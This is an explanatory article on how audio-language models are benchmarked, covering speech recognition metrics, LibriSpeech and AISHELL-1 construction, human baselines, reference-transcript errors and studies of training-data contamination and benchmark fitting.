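# Audio benchmarks for language models: speech recognition, sound classification, captioning and audio question answering, and what their scores leave out

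## How language models are tested on sound

An audio-language model is a language model that accepts sound as well as text and answers in text or sometimes speech. A user can give it a recording of a meeting and ask for a transcript, or a recording of a street and ask what is making the noise. Until a few years ago, each of those jobs needed its own system. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the move from systems for a single task, such as speech recognition (turning recorded speech into written words) or sound classification, to single models that cover many.

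Developers still grade audio-language models largely on datasets that researchers made for older systems. These datasets contain recordings of volunteers reading audiobooks, short clips of sounds such as dogs and rain, and everyday noises paired with one-sentence descriptions. Most are single-task benchmarks, which score one task with one metric. A good score on one of them may show only that the model can do that task on recordings of that kind, or it may indicate a broader ability to understand sound.

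### From air pressure to text

A recording starts as a waveform, a long list of numbers that track air pressure at the microphone. Audio-language models commonly take in 16,000 of these numbers per second of audio. Software cuts the waveform into short overlapping slices and measures how much energy each slice has at each pitch. The result is a spectrogram, which can be drawn as an image with time along the bottom and pitch up the side. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), on a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives typical settings: 25-millisecond slices, a new one starting every 10 milliseconds, and 128 bands of pitch.

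The audio encoder, a neural network, then compresses the spectrogram into a much shorter sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). In Qwen3.5-Omni each vector covers about 160 milliseconds of sound, so a ten-second clip goes from 160,000 pressure readings to 1,000 spectrogram slices to about 62 vectors. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, put the average word in natural conversation at about 250 milliseconds, so this model gets between one and two vectors per spoken word. Other designs produce vectors more often. The audio model in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), for example, produces one every 80 milliseconds.

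A language model first turns each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a vector. A small network, called the adapter or projector, converts the encoder's sound vectors to the same format so that the language model can use them. The adapter can be very simple. *Audio Flamingo Next* (Ghosh, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland whose adapter has two layers. The language model then processes the converted sound and the user's written question as one sequence and produces its answer token by token.

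An older arrangement, the transcript cascade, sends the recording through a speech recogniser and gives only the transcript to a text-only language model, whereas an audio-language model receives a representation of the sound itself. *MoE Adapter for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) notes that the cascade carries the recogniser's mistakes forward and loses non-verbal cues.

A language model that accepts audio may not handle every kind of sound equally well, because transcription dominates the training of many encoders and adapters. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) states that 90% of the training data for the model's encoder was speech recognition data and 10% was "audio understanding data". *FireRedAudio* (2026) describes training the adapter on transcription alone at first, with the encoder and the language model held fixed, because transcription gives dense and well-defined supervision.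 Nearly every moment of a speech recording has a matching word, and people rarely disagree about which word it is. A description of a street scene matches the sound less closely, and people are more likely to disagree about it. Some developers train on a wider range of sounds. Ghosh and colleagues include classification and captioning from the start, and *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) describes models with one encoder for speech and another for other sounds.

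### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark needs recordings, a reference for each recording, and a metric. The reference is a transcript, caption or answer made by a person, and the metric is a numerical score for how well the model's output matches it. Any departure from the reference counts against the model, even when the annotator made the mistake.

Dataset makers usually also divide the data into splits. Developers fit the model to the training split and use the development split to choose between versions of the model, for example to decide when to stop training. They compute the final score on the test split, which has to be unseen, because a program that only stored the training recordings with their transcripts would score perfectly on them without being able to transcribe anything new. The development split cannot replace the test split, because choosing the version that does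 best on the development split biases that score upward. The speakers and source recordings in the test split should also be unseen. If the same speaker, or pieces of the same long recording, appear in both the training and test splits, the model can score higher because it was trained on that voice or room.

Developers of small, purpose-built systems could keep test data out of training mostly by being careful. This is harder with models trained on enormous collections of web audio, which may include test material by accident. Researchers call this contamination. In *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models*, Yang, Ho and Lee (2025) regard it as a serious threat to the reliability of scores, partly because good audio data is expensive to make, so new benchmarks keep reusing old recordings. Among the benchmarks in their survey, eight draw on AudioSet, seven on LibriSpeech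 and five on Clotho.

### Counting wrong words

The standard metric for speech recognition is the word error rate, or WER. A scoring program lines up the model's transcript with the reference so that as few edits as possible turn one into the other, and counts the edits:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions (wrong words), D is the number of deletions (missing words), I is the number of insertions (words that nobody said), and N is the number of words in the reference. A lower score is better.

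If the speaker says "do not open the back door" and the model writes "do open the black door now", the transcript has one deletion ("not"), one substitution ("black" for "back") and one insertion ("now"). The reference has six words, so WER = 3/6, or 50%. For a whole test set, researchers normally divide the total number of errors by the total number of reference words, which gives long recordings more weight than short ones.

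Before counting errors, most scoring programs apply text normalisation, a set of rules that remove differences in punctuation, casing, spelling and number format. Without it, they would count an error when a model recognises a word correctly but writes "8" where the reference has "eight".

WER is quoted as a percentage, but it can exceed 100% because N counts only the words in the reference, while a model can insert any number of extra words. If the speaker says "yes" and the model writes "yes I think so", there are three insertions against one reference word, so the WER is 300%. An empty transcript scores exactly 100%, so any transcript with a higher WER is worse, by this measure, than none.

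A more serious weakness is that WER counts every word error equally. In the earlier sentence about the door, leaving out "the" gives "do not open back door", which is clumsy but safe, while leaving out "not" gives "do open the back door", the opposite of the instruction. Both transcripts have one deletion in six words, so both get a WER of about 17%. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, call WER "a blunt instrument" for this reason. The problem also affects comparisons between systems. *A text-to-text Alignment Algorithm* (2025) points out that improvements in WER often come from frequent words that carry little meaning, while errors in names, rare terms and technical vocabulary stay hidden in the total. A recogniser that drops half the drug names from a doctor's dictation could still have a low WER.

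For Mandarin, researchers generally use the character error rate (CER), the same ratio counted in characters. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so if N counted words, it would depend on how someone chose to divide the text. If the reference is 今天天气很好 ("the weather is very good today") and the model writes 今天天气很热 ("the weather is very hot today"), one character of six is wrong and the CER is about 17%.

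WER and CER are not interchangeable. If a model writes "black" for "back" in the English sentence and makes no other mistake, it gets one word in six wrong, which is a WER of 17%. The same mistake adds one letter to a sentence of 25 characters, including spaces, which is a CER of 4%. So a CER of 4% on a Mandarin test and a WER of 4% on an English one don't show that a model is equally good at both languages.

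### Accuracy and the level of luck

For tasks with a fixed set of right answers, the usual metric is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. If the model writes free text, evaluators have to decide whether an answer like "that sounds like a dog" matches the reference "dog barking". Ghosh and colleagues either require an exact match with the reference or use a separate model to find the nearest label on the list. When their model answers a multiple-choice question at length, they use text-matching rules to extract the chosen option.

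An accuracy score also needs to be compared with the chance level, which is the average score from blind guessing. If each question has k options and one right answer, the chance level is 1/k, or 50% with two options, 25% with four and 2% with fifty. A score of 55% is therefore only slightly above chance on a yes-or-no test, but well above it on a test with four options.

Multiple-choice scores can be roughly corrected for guessing. If a model can work out the answer to a share p of the questions and guesses evenly among k options on the rest, its expected accuracy is p + (1 − p)/k. With four options and a score of 55%, p is 40%, so lucky guesses would account for the other 15 percentage points. This is a crude estimate, since a model may well rule out two options and guess between the others. On a small test, the number of lucky guesses can also vary noticeably. Over 100 four-option questions,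 a model that only guesses will average 25 right answers with a standard deviation of a little over four, so 30 right answers are weak evidence that a model did more than guess.

Chance is the lowest baseline one might use. If 60% of the right answers on a yes-or-no test are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" scores 60%. A language model may score even higher by picking the option that seems most plausible given the wording of the question, so some researchers also measure a no-audio baseline, the model's score when it is given the question without the recording.

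### Four tasks for one recording

Nearly all tests of sound understanding fall into four families: speech recognition, classification, audio captioning and audio question answering. An invented recording illustrates the differences. In a kitchen, a dog barks twice, a woman says "the kettle is on" in an irritated voice, and then the kettle starts to whistle.

| Task | What the model gets with the recording | A correct output | Usual metric |
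|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | An instruction to transcribe | "the kettle is on" | WER or CER |
| Classification | A list of labels: dog, rain, siren, car horn | "dog" | Accuracy, where one label is right |
| Audio captioning | An instruction to describe the sounds | "A dog barks and a woman speaks before a kettle whistles." | Similarity to human captions |
| Audio question answering | "Does the dog bark before the woman speaks?" | "yes" | Accuracy |

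A perfect transcript of the woman's speech omits the dog and the kettle, the label "dog" omits the woman, and the caption describes most of the scene but not what she said. None of the four outputs includes her irritation, although a different question or list of labels could have tested for it. Each task scores a model on only one part of the recording.

An average of scores across the four benchmark families would have no clear meaning. Ghosh and colleagues report results from all four for one model, Audio Flamingo Next. It had a word error rate of 1.54% on the easier LibriSpeech test set, 86.2% accuracy on NonSpeech7k (human sounds other than speech), 0.52 on Clotho by the captioning metric CIDEr, and 74.2% on MMAU, a broad multiple-choice test. Lower is better for word error rate but higher is better for the other three, and CIDEr is not a percentage.

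### What a good score might license

If a model has not seen the test split before, a good score is solid evidence that it would do about as well on more recordings from the same source, with the same task and scoring. Extending that conclusion to recordings from other sources or to other abilities, as people tend to do, requires further evidence.

Ghosh and colleagues, who developed Audio Flamingo Next, warn that training aimed at benchmarks can produce models that do well on curated test sets but generalise poorly to long, noisy and varied real-world audio. The warning helps them promote their own model, which they trained on a much broader collection, but poor generalisation is also what one would expect when most of a field tunes its systems against the same few datasets.

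Other abilities are harder to infer from a score, because a correct answer does not show how the model reached it. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) discusses a benchmark called LISTEN, which separates the emotion in a speaker's words from the emotion in the voice. When the two conflict, models often follow the words. On ordinary recordings, where angry people mostly say angry things, a model that did this would score well on emotion recognition while making little use of the voice.

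Low scores can mislead too. Jo and colleagues built small audio-language models around five different encoders and compared each complete model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with that of a simple classifier fitted directly to the encoder's output. For one of the encoders, on a dataset of single musical notes called NSynth, the classifier was right 97% of the time and the complete model 14%, even though the information was still recoverable from the complete model's last layer. When the researchers retrained only the small set of weights that score the answer letters, accuracy across six tasks rose by 30 to 42 percentage points on average, depending on the encoder, which shows that much of the models' apparent inability to tell sounds apart was a failure to pick the right letter.

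## LibriSpeech: transcribing English audiobooks

LibriSpeech contains about 1,000 hours of people reading English books aloud, paired with the text of those books. It dates from 2015, and developers of audio-language models still report scores on its two test sets, test-clean and test-other. The best systems now get about one word in a hundred wrong on test-clean, so few that mistakes in the reference text can account for a sizeable part of their error rate.

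### From audiobook to test item

In *Librispeech*, Panayotov, Chen and colleagues (2015) describe building the corpus from two free collections. LibriVox publishes volunteers' recordings of out-of-copyright books, and Project Gutenberg publishes the texts of such books. Nobody had to transcribe the recordings, because the text the volunteers read from already existed. The hard part was matching the words to the right seconds of audio.

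According to Chiou's *LIBRISPEECH*, the team automatically aligned each recording with the book text, cut it into segments, and removed segments with noisy transcripts. The alignment software was trained on VoxForge, a volunteer collection of around 100 hours. The filter probably made the corpus easier to transcribe as well as more accurate. The software may fail to match audio to the text because the reader skipped a line or because the passage is mumbled or noisy, and the filter would remove the audio in either case.

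The team also excluded genres such as "Dramatic Reading", in which several people share a chapter. They needed recordings with a single, known reader so that no speaker would appear in both the training and test splits. They ran software that detects changes of speaker and checked the suspicious chapters by hand. They also dropped a small number of recordings with severe audio problems.

*Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* (ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the finished corpus has 5,831 chapters from 1,568 books, read by 2,484 people. Panayotov's team balanced men and women, but gender is the only demographic information the corpus gives about its readers, so researchers can't use its labels to check whether a recogniser does worse on older readers or on people who learned English as adults.

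About 960 hours of LibriSpeech are for training, and the development and test sets are each a little over five hours long. *ASR Error Correction using Large Language Models* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2024) gives the word counts for the test sets, which are useful for converting error percentages into numbers of errors.

| | test-clean | test-other |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Speakers | 20 women, 20 men | 17 women, 16 men |
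| Utterances | 2,620 | 2,939 |
| Words in the references | about 53,000 | about 52,000 |

The reference transcripts have no punctuation and do not distinguish upper from lower case, so a model gets no credit for correct punctuation or capitalization. Like any plain transcript, they also omit how the reader spoke.

### How speakers became "clean" or "other"

Panayotov and colleagues sorted speakers into LibriSpeech's "clean" and "other" subsets by how badly an older recogniser transcribed them, not by background noise, as the names suggest. They trained the recogniser's acoustic model, the part that maps sound to speech units, on recordings of people reading *Wall Street Journal* articles. For each book, they added a simple language model, built from the book's own text, that predicts each word from the one before. Because this model covered the book's vocabulary, the recogniser's errors probably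 reflected the voice and the recording more than unusual words.

The team ranked the speakers by WER and split the list roughly in the middle, labelling the half with lower WERs "clean" and the rest "other". They report that the clean training sets have, on average, better recording quality and accents closer to US English. A well-recorded Scottish reader could therefore have ended up in "other".

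For test-clean, the team drew 40 speakers at random from the clean half and used about eight minutes from each. For test-other, they "deliberately chose more challenging data" by ranking the speakers from easiest to hardest and picking at random from the third quartile. Söhler, Irigoyen and Kirkedal (2025) describe the selection the same way in *Quantizing Whisper*.

The third quartile runs from the middle of a ranking to the three-quarter mark, so the hardest quarter of the list could not enter the test set. It is not entirely clear from the paper which list this was. The excluded group is about 308 people, or an eighth of the whole corpus, if the list was the "other" half alone, which has 1,232 speakers, and a quarter of the corpus if it was the full ranking. The first reading is more likely, because the team wanted test-other to be challenging, and under the second reading it would contain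 only the easier part of the "other" half.

The team may have had a good reason to avoid the speakers with the highest WER, since a very high WER can mean that the text doesn't match the recording, which would make for a poor test. But this leaves test-other with moderately difficult readers, so it doesn't measure how well a model transcribes the voices that gave the 2015 recogniser the most trouble. Those speakers were still in the corpus after unreliable segments and bad recordings had been removed.

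ElGhazaly and colleagues chose test-other for their experiments because they consider its lower speech quality and background noise more representative of real-world conditions. It may well be noisier than test-clean, but every speaker is still a volunteer reading a book alone, not talking with other people as in a meeting or phone call.

The small number of speakers also limits what one can conclude. ElGhazaly and colleagues found that Whisper-small, a recogniser from OpenAI, had a WER of 11.69% for the women in test-other and 9.07% for the men. The gap is large, but test-other has only 17 women and 16 men. If one reader's WER rose from 5% to 15%, the average for that reader's group would rise by about 0.6 percentage points, so a few unusual voices could account for much of the gap. When the researchers trained the model further on sets with different shares of women, the gap grew and shrank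 without a clear pattern.

### Eleven years of scores

HyperAI's *Speech Recognition On Librispeech Test Clean* lists a test-clean WER of 8.0% for a statistical recogniser of the type that came before neural networks and 5.5% for a hybrid that included a neural network, but it names no paper for either. *Deep Speech 2* (December 2015) reported 5.33% on test-clean and 13.25% on test-other for a neural recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu. The recogniser's predecessor had scored 7.89% and 21.74%.

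*WER are we?*, a community list of results on GitHub, gives figures for two influential designs from the years in between, Conformer and HuBERT. The most recent scores come from developers' model cards, the documents that accompany a released model. LLM Reference's *LibriSpeech WER* quotes these scores, but only for test-clean.

| System | Date | test-clean WER | test-other WER |
|---|---|---|---|
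| Deep Speech 2 | December 2015 | 5.33% | 13.25% |
| Conformer | May 2020 | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| HuBERT | June 2021 | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | scored September 2026 | 1.52% | – |
| Parakeet Ultra (Moondream) | scored September 2026 | 1.41% | – |
| Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe (NVIDIA) | scored October 2026 | 1.09% | – |

The audio-language model Audio Flamingo Next, at 1.54%, is in the same range.

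Most of the improvement on test-clean happened early. The WER fell by almost two thirds between the end of 2015 and the spring of 2020, then took more than six years to fall from 1.9% to 1.09%. *Deep Speech 2* had suggested that there was probably "little room" for a general recogniser to improve on clean read speech without further adaptation to the type of material. That was wrong by a wide margin unless all later improvements count as adaptation, and the paper's own system had already trained on all 960 hours of LibriSpeech's training data.

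Nemotron's 1.09% on test-clean is about 580 word errors. Parakeet Ultra makes about 750 and the older Parakeet about 800. If errors were independent, a difference of 50 or 60 between two systems would be only about one and a half times the standard deviation expected from chance, so the order of the two Parakeet models is uncertain. The gap of about 170 errors between Nemotron and Parakeet Ultra is too large to be explained by chance.

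Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Three groups tested Whisper-small on test-other without further training. Ma and colleagues report a WER of 7.20%, ElGhazaly and colleagues 10.26%, and Söhler and colleagues 11.88%. Differences in text normalisation probably don't fully explain the gap, because they would normally show up on test-clean too, where Söhler's team reports 3.48% and Ma's team reports 3.52% for the English-only version of the model. None of the three papers explains the discrepancy. Söhler and colleagues also found that storing the model's weights at lower precision, which discards information, improved its WER on test-other from 11.88% to 10.65%. A difference of a point on test-other is therefore weak evidence that one system is better, unless the same people scored both in the same way.

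### The human score

Many comparisons of machines and people on LibriSpeech are based on the human WERs reported in *Deep Speech 2*, which are 5.83% on test-clean and 12.69% on test-other. By that measure, the Baidu system was already slightly better than people on test-clean and slightly worse on test-other, and a current system with a WER of 1.09% on test-clean makes less than a fifth as many errors as people.

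The people were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Two workers transcribed each clip, which typically lasted about five seconds, and the researchers kept the better transcript. Workers could replay the clip as often as they liked and spent an average of about 27 seconds on each transcription. The researchers then scored the transcripts they kept against the existing references, as they would for a machine.

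This probably makes people look worse at recognizing speech than they are. A worker who types quickly makes spelling mistakes, and one who hears a name from a Victorian novel in a five-second clip can't know how the author spelled it. Each misspelling counts as a wrong word even if the worker heard the clip perfectly.

Reviewers for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the paper in 2016, raised the same objection. One wrote that people's WER is around 1% on most clean speech. Another pointed to a 1997 comparison by Richard Lippmann, in which human listeners had error rates of 1 to 2% on *Wall Street Journal* test sets, and less than 0.5% when they worked as a committee. The crowd workers in *Deep Speech 2* had error rates of 5 to 8% on such recordings. The second reviewer asked for changes to the abstract, experiments and conclusions.

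The Wall Street Journal figures suggest that the crowdsourcing method made the human error rate several times too high. If it did the same on LibriSpeech, careful listeners would score near the best current systems on test-clean. This extrapolates from one kind of read speech to another, and nobody seems to have measured careful listeners on LibriSpeech directly. The 5.83% figure is good evidence that recognisers outperform hurried, non-expert transcribers, but only weak evidence of how accurately people can transcribe speech.

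### Mistakes in the reference

LibriSpeech's references are the words the reader was supposed to say. If a volunteer reads "toward" where the page has "towards", the reference no longer matches the audio. Different editions of a book can cause the same mismatch. Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, compared two digital copies of the same books and found small differences, such as "in coloured silks" in one and "in silks" in the other.

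It is unclear how common such errors are in the test sets. *Deep Speech 2* puts the label error in its test sets at "rarely more than 1%" but doesn't explain how it was measured. *ESB* (2022), a collection of speech recognition tests, classifies LibriSpeech's transcripts as automatic and does not correct them. Nobody appears to have published a word-by-word audit of the test sets' reference transcripts.

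Such audits exist for other datasets. For Switchboard, a set of recorded phone conversations, *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) describes how a professional linguist corrected the references with the help of four independent human transcriptions. Most of the changes fixed errors introduced by a faulty script for converting file formats. For VoxPopuli, a set of speeches in the European Parliament, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, looked for places where four recognisers all disagreed with the reference in the same way. They flagged roughly 3% of all reference words, and 93% of the flagged edits also appeared in a set of human corrections. LibriSpeech is probably cleaner than VoxPopuli, since its readers had the text in front of them, but even a rate of 0.5% would mean about 265 wrong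 words in test-clean, almost half of Nemotron's total error count.

Errors in the references can reverse a ranking, not just add a constant to every score. Suppose that 300 words of the test-clean reference are wrong. System A transcribes what the reader said in all 300 places and makes 400 mistakes elsewhere. The scoring program counts 700 errors, for a WER of 1.32%. System B makes 500 mistakes elsewhere but happens to reproduce 200 of the wrong reference words. It gets 600 errors and a WER of 1.13%, so it ranks above A although it is the worse transcriber.

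A recogniser might reproduce a wrong reference because the printed wording is more natural than what the reader said, or because training has fitted it to the benchmark. Lebryk and colleagues at the voice-AI company Hume AI tested 11 open recognisers for the second possibility. In one test they used passages where the reference contradicts the audio, and in another they silenced a spoken number and checked whether the model still wrote it. Their third test used spelling, since LibriSpeech's books contain both "anyone" and "any one", which sound identical. A model that always writes one form gets a switching score of 0, and a model that alternates at random gets at most 0.5. A score reliably above 0.5 means something in the recording other than the word itself predicts which spelling the model uses.

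Lebryk and colleagues conclude that this kind of fitting is common among the highest-scoring models on two public benchmarks, VoxPopuli and LibriSpeech. They mostly analyze VoxPopuli and treat LibriSpeech as an extension, so the evidence about audiobooks is narrower. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), which calls both datasets staples of speech recognition leaderboards, reports that most of the models it tested showed signs of fitting on at least one such test.

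The behaviour also depended on the voice. It persisted when Lebryk and colleagues used synthetic copies of the voices in the test sets, but weakened with new speakers from the same kind of source. For LibriSpeech, they collected 2026 recordings from 14 LibriVox readers who had started after the models' training ended. Outside the benchmark, the models mostly transcribed faithfully. The fitted models can therefore still be good recognisers, but part of their advantage on the benchmark would disappear with new audiobook readers.

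Some words also have more than one correct spelling. *asr_eval* (2026), a set of scoring tools, estimates that 1 to 2% of the words in clear, high-quality speech can be written in different ways, and notes that half the errors of a model with a 3% WER could therefore be spurious. Text normalisation handles some of these words, and models often pick the expected form anyway, but such words are about as common as all of a leading system's errors on test-clean. McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, scored recognisers against several transcripts in deliberately different styles and concluded that published WERs probably overstate content errors significantly.

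*Audio Interaction Model* (2026) sorts 98 LibriSpeech errors from a recent model into four groups. About 60% were small deviations in sound or spelling, 21% involved rare words or long and complicated sentences, 14% were mistakes in function words such as "the" and "of", and in 4% the model got stuck repeating itself. The analysis does not separate real mishearings in the first group from spellings that a reader might accept. The second group matters most to someone who wants to know whether a model will get names right.

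### Test sentences in the training text

The books in LibriSpeech are public, and developers have trained language models on Project Gutenberg for years. Tseng and colleagues, at Samsung's AI centre in Cambridge, investigated how much of the benchmark had leaked into training data this way. A model trained on one of the books has the words of the reference transcript in its training data, but not the recording.

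The researchers started with the Pile, a public collection of text that several open language models trained on. They used LibriSpeech's metadata to identify the 210 books read in its development and test sets, then searched the Pile for near-copies of each one by measuring textual overlap. They checked candidate matches by hand to find the level of overlap that marks a true duplicate. The matching books contain 6,873 of the 11,126 utterances in those sets, or 62%. The researchers list four other public training collections that include Gutenberg books, and note that Meta's first Llama model trained on each Gutenberg book about twice, on average.

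Common Voice, another speech benchmark, has the same problem. Its volunteers read out sentences, many of them from Wikipedia. Tseng and colleagues found 10,388 of its 32,796 English development and test utterances (32%) word for word in Wikipedia articles that are in the Pile. The true share may be higher, since their search missed sentences with slightly different wording.

To see whether the leak matters, they measured perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a language model is about a text. With p as the probability that the model gives each token, based on the tokens before it, and n as the number of words, the formula is:

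perplexity = exp(−(sum of log p) / n)

A perplexity of 100 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. A model that has memorised a sentence should have a low perplexity on it.

Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the Pile, had slightly lower perplexity on the leaked sentences than on the others, but the leaked sentences might simply be easier to predict. Tseng and colleagues checked this with much simpler models that count short word sequences and had trained on neither group. These models also predicted the leaked sentences better, so the Pythia result could not be attributed to memorisation.

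The researchers therefore trained their own pairs of models from scratch. One model in each pair trained on ordinary text, and the other trained for the same number of steps on the same kind of text with 82 books mixed in. These were the books behind the LibriSpeech utterances that were missing from the Pile, so "leaked" in this part of the study refers to sentences from the 82 books.

In one pair, the leaked sentences had a perplexity of 126.34 without the books and 123.84 with them, a drop of 2%. The improvement was largest for the biggest model, at 6.9 billion parameters. Adding more ordinary training text, up to 60 billion tokens, did not reduce the improvement. When the books appeared twice in the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, perplexity fell by 4.7 on the leaked sentences and by 0.8 on the rest.

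To check whether any novels would have helped, the researchers trained another model of that size with 82 random books from LibriSpeech's *training* set. Perplexity on the leaked sentences fell by just 0.6, so most of the effect came from training on the books that contained those sentences.

### From probabilities to errors

Tseng and colleagues then built a speech recogniser around each language model by connecting it to an existing speech encoder, WavLM Large. They trained only the small projector between the two, using the LibriSpeech training set, and kept the weights of the encoder and the language model fixed. The table gives the WERs for the recognisers with 6.9 billion parameters, averaged over five runs.

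| Test material | Sentences | WER without the leak | WER with the leak | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dev-clean | not leaked | 3.28% | 2.77% | −0.51 |
| dev-clean | leaked | 3.59% | 3.77% | +0.18 |
| dev-other | not leaked | 7.39% | 7.01% | −0.38 |
| dev-other | leaked | 6.51% | 5.93% | −0.58 |
| test-clean | not leaked | 3.96% | 3.61% | −0.35 |
| test-clean | leaked | 3.94% | 3.50% | −0.44 |
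| test-other | not leaked | 6.88% | 6.89% | +0.01 |
| test-other | leaked | 6.85% | 6.97% | +0.12 |

On test-clean, the WER for leaked sentences fell from 3.94% to 3.50%. The WER for the other sentences, which the leak can't have helped, fell by only 0.09 points less. On test-other, the leaked sentences got slightly worse. Across the four sets, the leaked sentences improved by an average of 0.18 points and the others by 0.31, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. The differences probably come from chance variation between the two language models. The researchers also checked the transcripts by hand and found no obvious difference in the kinds of errors.

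The perplexities were more consistent. With the recording available, the recogniser's perplexity on leaked test-clean sentences fell from 1.161 to 1.156, which corresponds to a rise in the typical probability of each correct word from 86.1% to 86.5%. The shift is real but small, because the recording already determines most of the words. A recogniser outputs the most probable sentence it can find, so a shift this small would change the transcript only where two candidates were almost tied. Tseng and colleagues offer much the same explanation, that the gain was too small to change the order of the candidates.

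A second version of the experiment, in which the recognisers had to produce capitals and punctuation as in the original books, showed slight signs of an effect. The character error rate for leaked test-clean sentences fell from 6.13% to 5.80%, while the rate for the others fell from 6.59% to 6.55%. On dev-clean, neither group changed much, and on dev-other, the sentences that had not leaked improved more.

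On this evidence, leaked text did not cause the long fall in LibriSpeech error rates. An effect of about a tenth of a point is far too small to explain a drop from 5.33% to 1.09%, and Conformer had reached 1.9% by 2020 with a small language model of an older type. Lebryk and colleagues also think leaked text has a relatively small effect on WER, and they consider training aimed at the test a bigger problem. However, a tenth of a point is about the gap between the two Parakeet models near the top of the current ranking.

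The study did not test several stronger forms of contamination. It froze the language model, which limits how far the model can adapt to speech, while some developers train the whole system together. The language models in the recognisers were trained on 30 billion tokens, about a tenth of the Pile, and the leaked books appeared only once. Since the perplexity effect grew with model size and repetition, a much larger model trained on each book several times might gain more. The study also did not cover leaked audio. LibriVox's recordings are as public as the books, so a model trained on large amounts of web audio may have trained on the test recordings. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public ranking of recognisers, says it can't fully rule out contamination, and compares each model's results across several datasets to spot any that are suspiciously good.

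Outsiders can't search the training data of closed models, so Ma and colleagues quizzed GPT-4 instead. They gave it an original sentence from a test set, a paraphrase, and the option "none", and asked which one came from the dataset. GPT-4 picked the original for 33% of 100 test-other sentences, compared with 2% and 9% for two datasets with restricted access, which suggests some exposure to the books. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) cautions that such quizzes may be unreliable on closed models, because their developers add safeguards against reproducing training text, which can hide memorisation.

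Ma and colleagues used GPT-4 to correct the output of speech recognisers, and one of their examples shows how hard it is to tell memory from competence. The reference transcript describes an operation in which "the stomach may be removed entire without spilling its contents". All five of the recogniser's candidate transcripts had "spinning", which GPT-4 changed to "spilling". Someone with a good command of English would make the same correction without knowing the book. The overall results give little support to memorisation as the main explanation. With one recogniser, GPT-4's corrections cut the WER by 16% on test-other, but by 33% on a set of TED talks and 27% on a set derived from Common Voice, where GPT-4 had recognised fewer of the original sentences. However, that recogniser was trained only on LibriSpeech, so it also left more mistakes to correct on the other two sets.

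## AISHELL: transcribing Mandarin read aloud

AISHELL-1 is the usual Mandarin counterpart to LibriSpeech. It contains over 170 hours of speech from 400 people reading prepared sentences aloud. The best recognisers now get fewer than one character in 150 wrong on its test set, but they make many times more errors on Mandarin meetings, regional speech and conversations that mix Mandarin with English.

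### From prepared sentences to test items

Bu, Du and colleagues (2017) describe in *AISHELL-1* how a Beijing company built the corpus. They write that the only open Mandarin corpus at the time was Tsinghua University's THCHS30, which had around 30 hours of speech from 50 speakers.

The company had a stock of about 500,000 common sentences in 11 subject areas. AISHELL-1 covers five of them: finance, science and technology, sports, entertainment and news. It leaves out areas such as voice commands and spelled-out English. Staff removed sentences longer than 25 words and those with politically sensitive, private, pornographic or violent content.

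Speakers read the sentences into a high-fidelity microphone while Android phones and iPhones also recorded them. AISHELL-1 contains only the microphone recordings. Annotators transcribed the speech, and the company dropped every recording whose transcript did not match the prepared text. This probably makes the reference transcripts more reliable than LibriSpeech's, which come straight from printed books. But it may also have removed difficult recordings. Many Chinese characters sound alike, so an annotator who hears an unfamiliar name often can't tell how to write it. The company also removed obvious mispronunciations, although a recogniser has to cope with them in ordinary speech.

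The speakers were mostly young and northern. Of the 400, 316 were aged 16 to 25 and only 13 were over 40. In all, 333 came from northern China, and standard Mandarin is based on northern speech. The test set has 7,176 utterances from 20 speakers, 13 men and 7 women, none of whom appear in the training data. If they are typical of the corpus, about three come from the south and probably no more than one is over 40. The paper gives the test set's length as five hours, but 20 speakers at its figure of 26 minutes each would make nearly nine.

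### Why researchers count characters

Because written Chinese has no spaces between words, a word error rate would depend on the software that divides the text. Bu and colleagues matched the text against a dictionary, while *AISHELL-2* (Du, Na and colleagues, 2018) used a toolkit called Jieba. The name 北京大学 ("Peking University") could count as one word or as two, "Beijing" and "university". If a recogniser gets one of its four characters wrong, the word error rate is 100% or 50% depending on the division, but the character error rate (CER) is 25% either way.

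Counting characters also tends to give lower error rates than counting words. *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026) reports a much lower error rate for Mandarin than for six other languages, probably, it says, because Mandarin was scored in characters. That can't be the only reason, since Japanese was also scored in characters and had a high error rate.

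CER counts every wrong character equally, however close it sounds to the correct one. In an AISHELL-1 example from *Phoneme-Guided Initialization for LLM-based Speech Recognition* (2026), a recogniser wrote 之 (zhī) for 至 (zhì), though the two differ only in tone.

### The same recogniser on other recordings

Bu and colleagues trained three recognisers on AISHELL-1 and also tested them on the parallel phone recordings and on THCHS30.

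| Recogniser | AISHELL-1 test set | iPhone | Android | THCHS30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | 12.23% | 12.64% | 11.88% | 32.23% |
| Neural model | 8.42% | 12.42% | 10.81% | 28.15% |
| Neural model, improved training | 7.62% | 10.90% | 10.09% | 25.00% |

The best recogniser made 32% more errors on the Android recordings than on the microphone recordings, and 43% more on the iPhone ones. The devices recorded at the same time, so the speakers and sentences should be much the same. The device therefore probably caused most of the difference.

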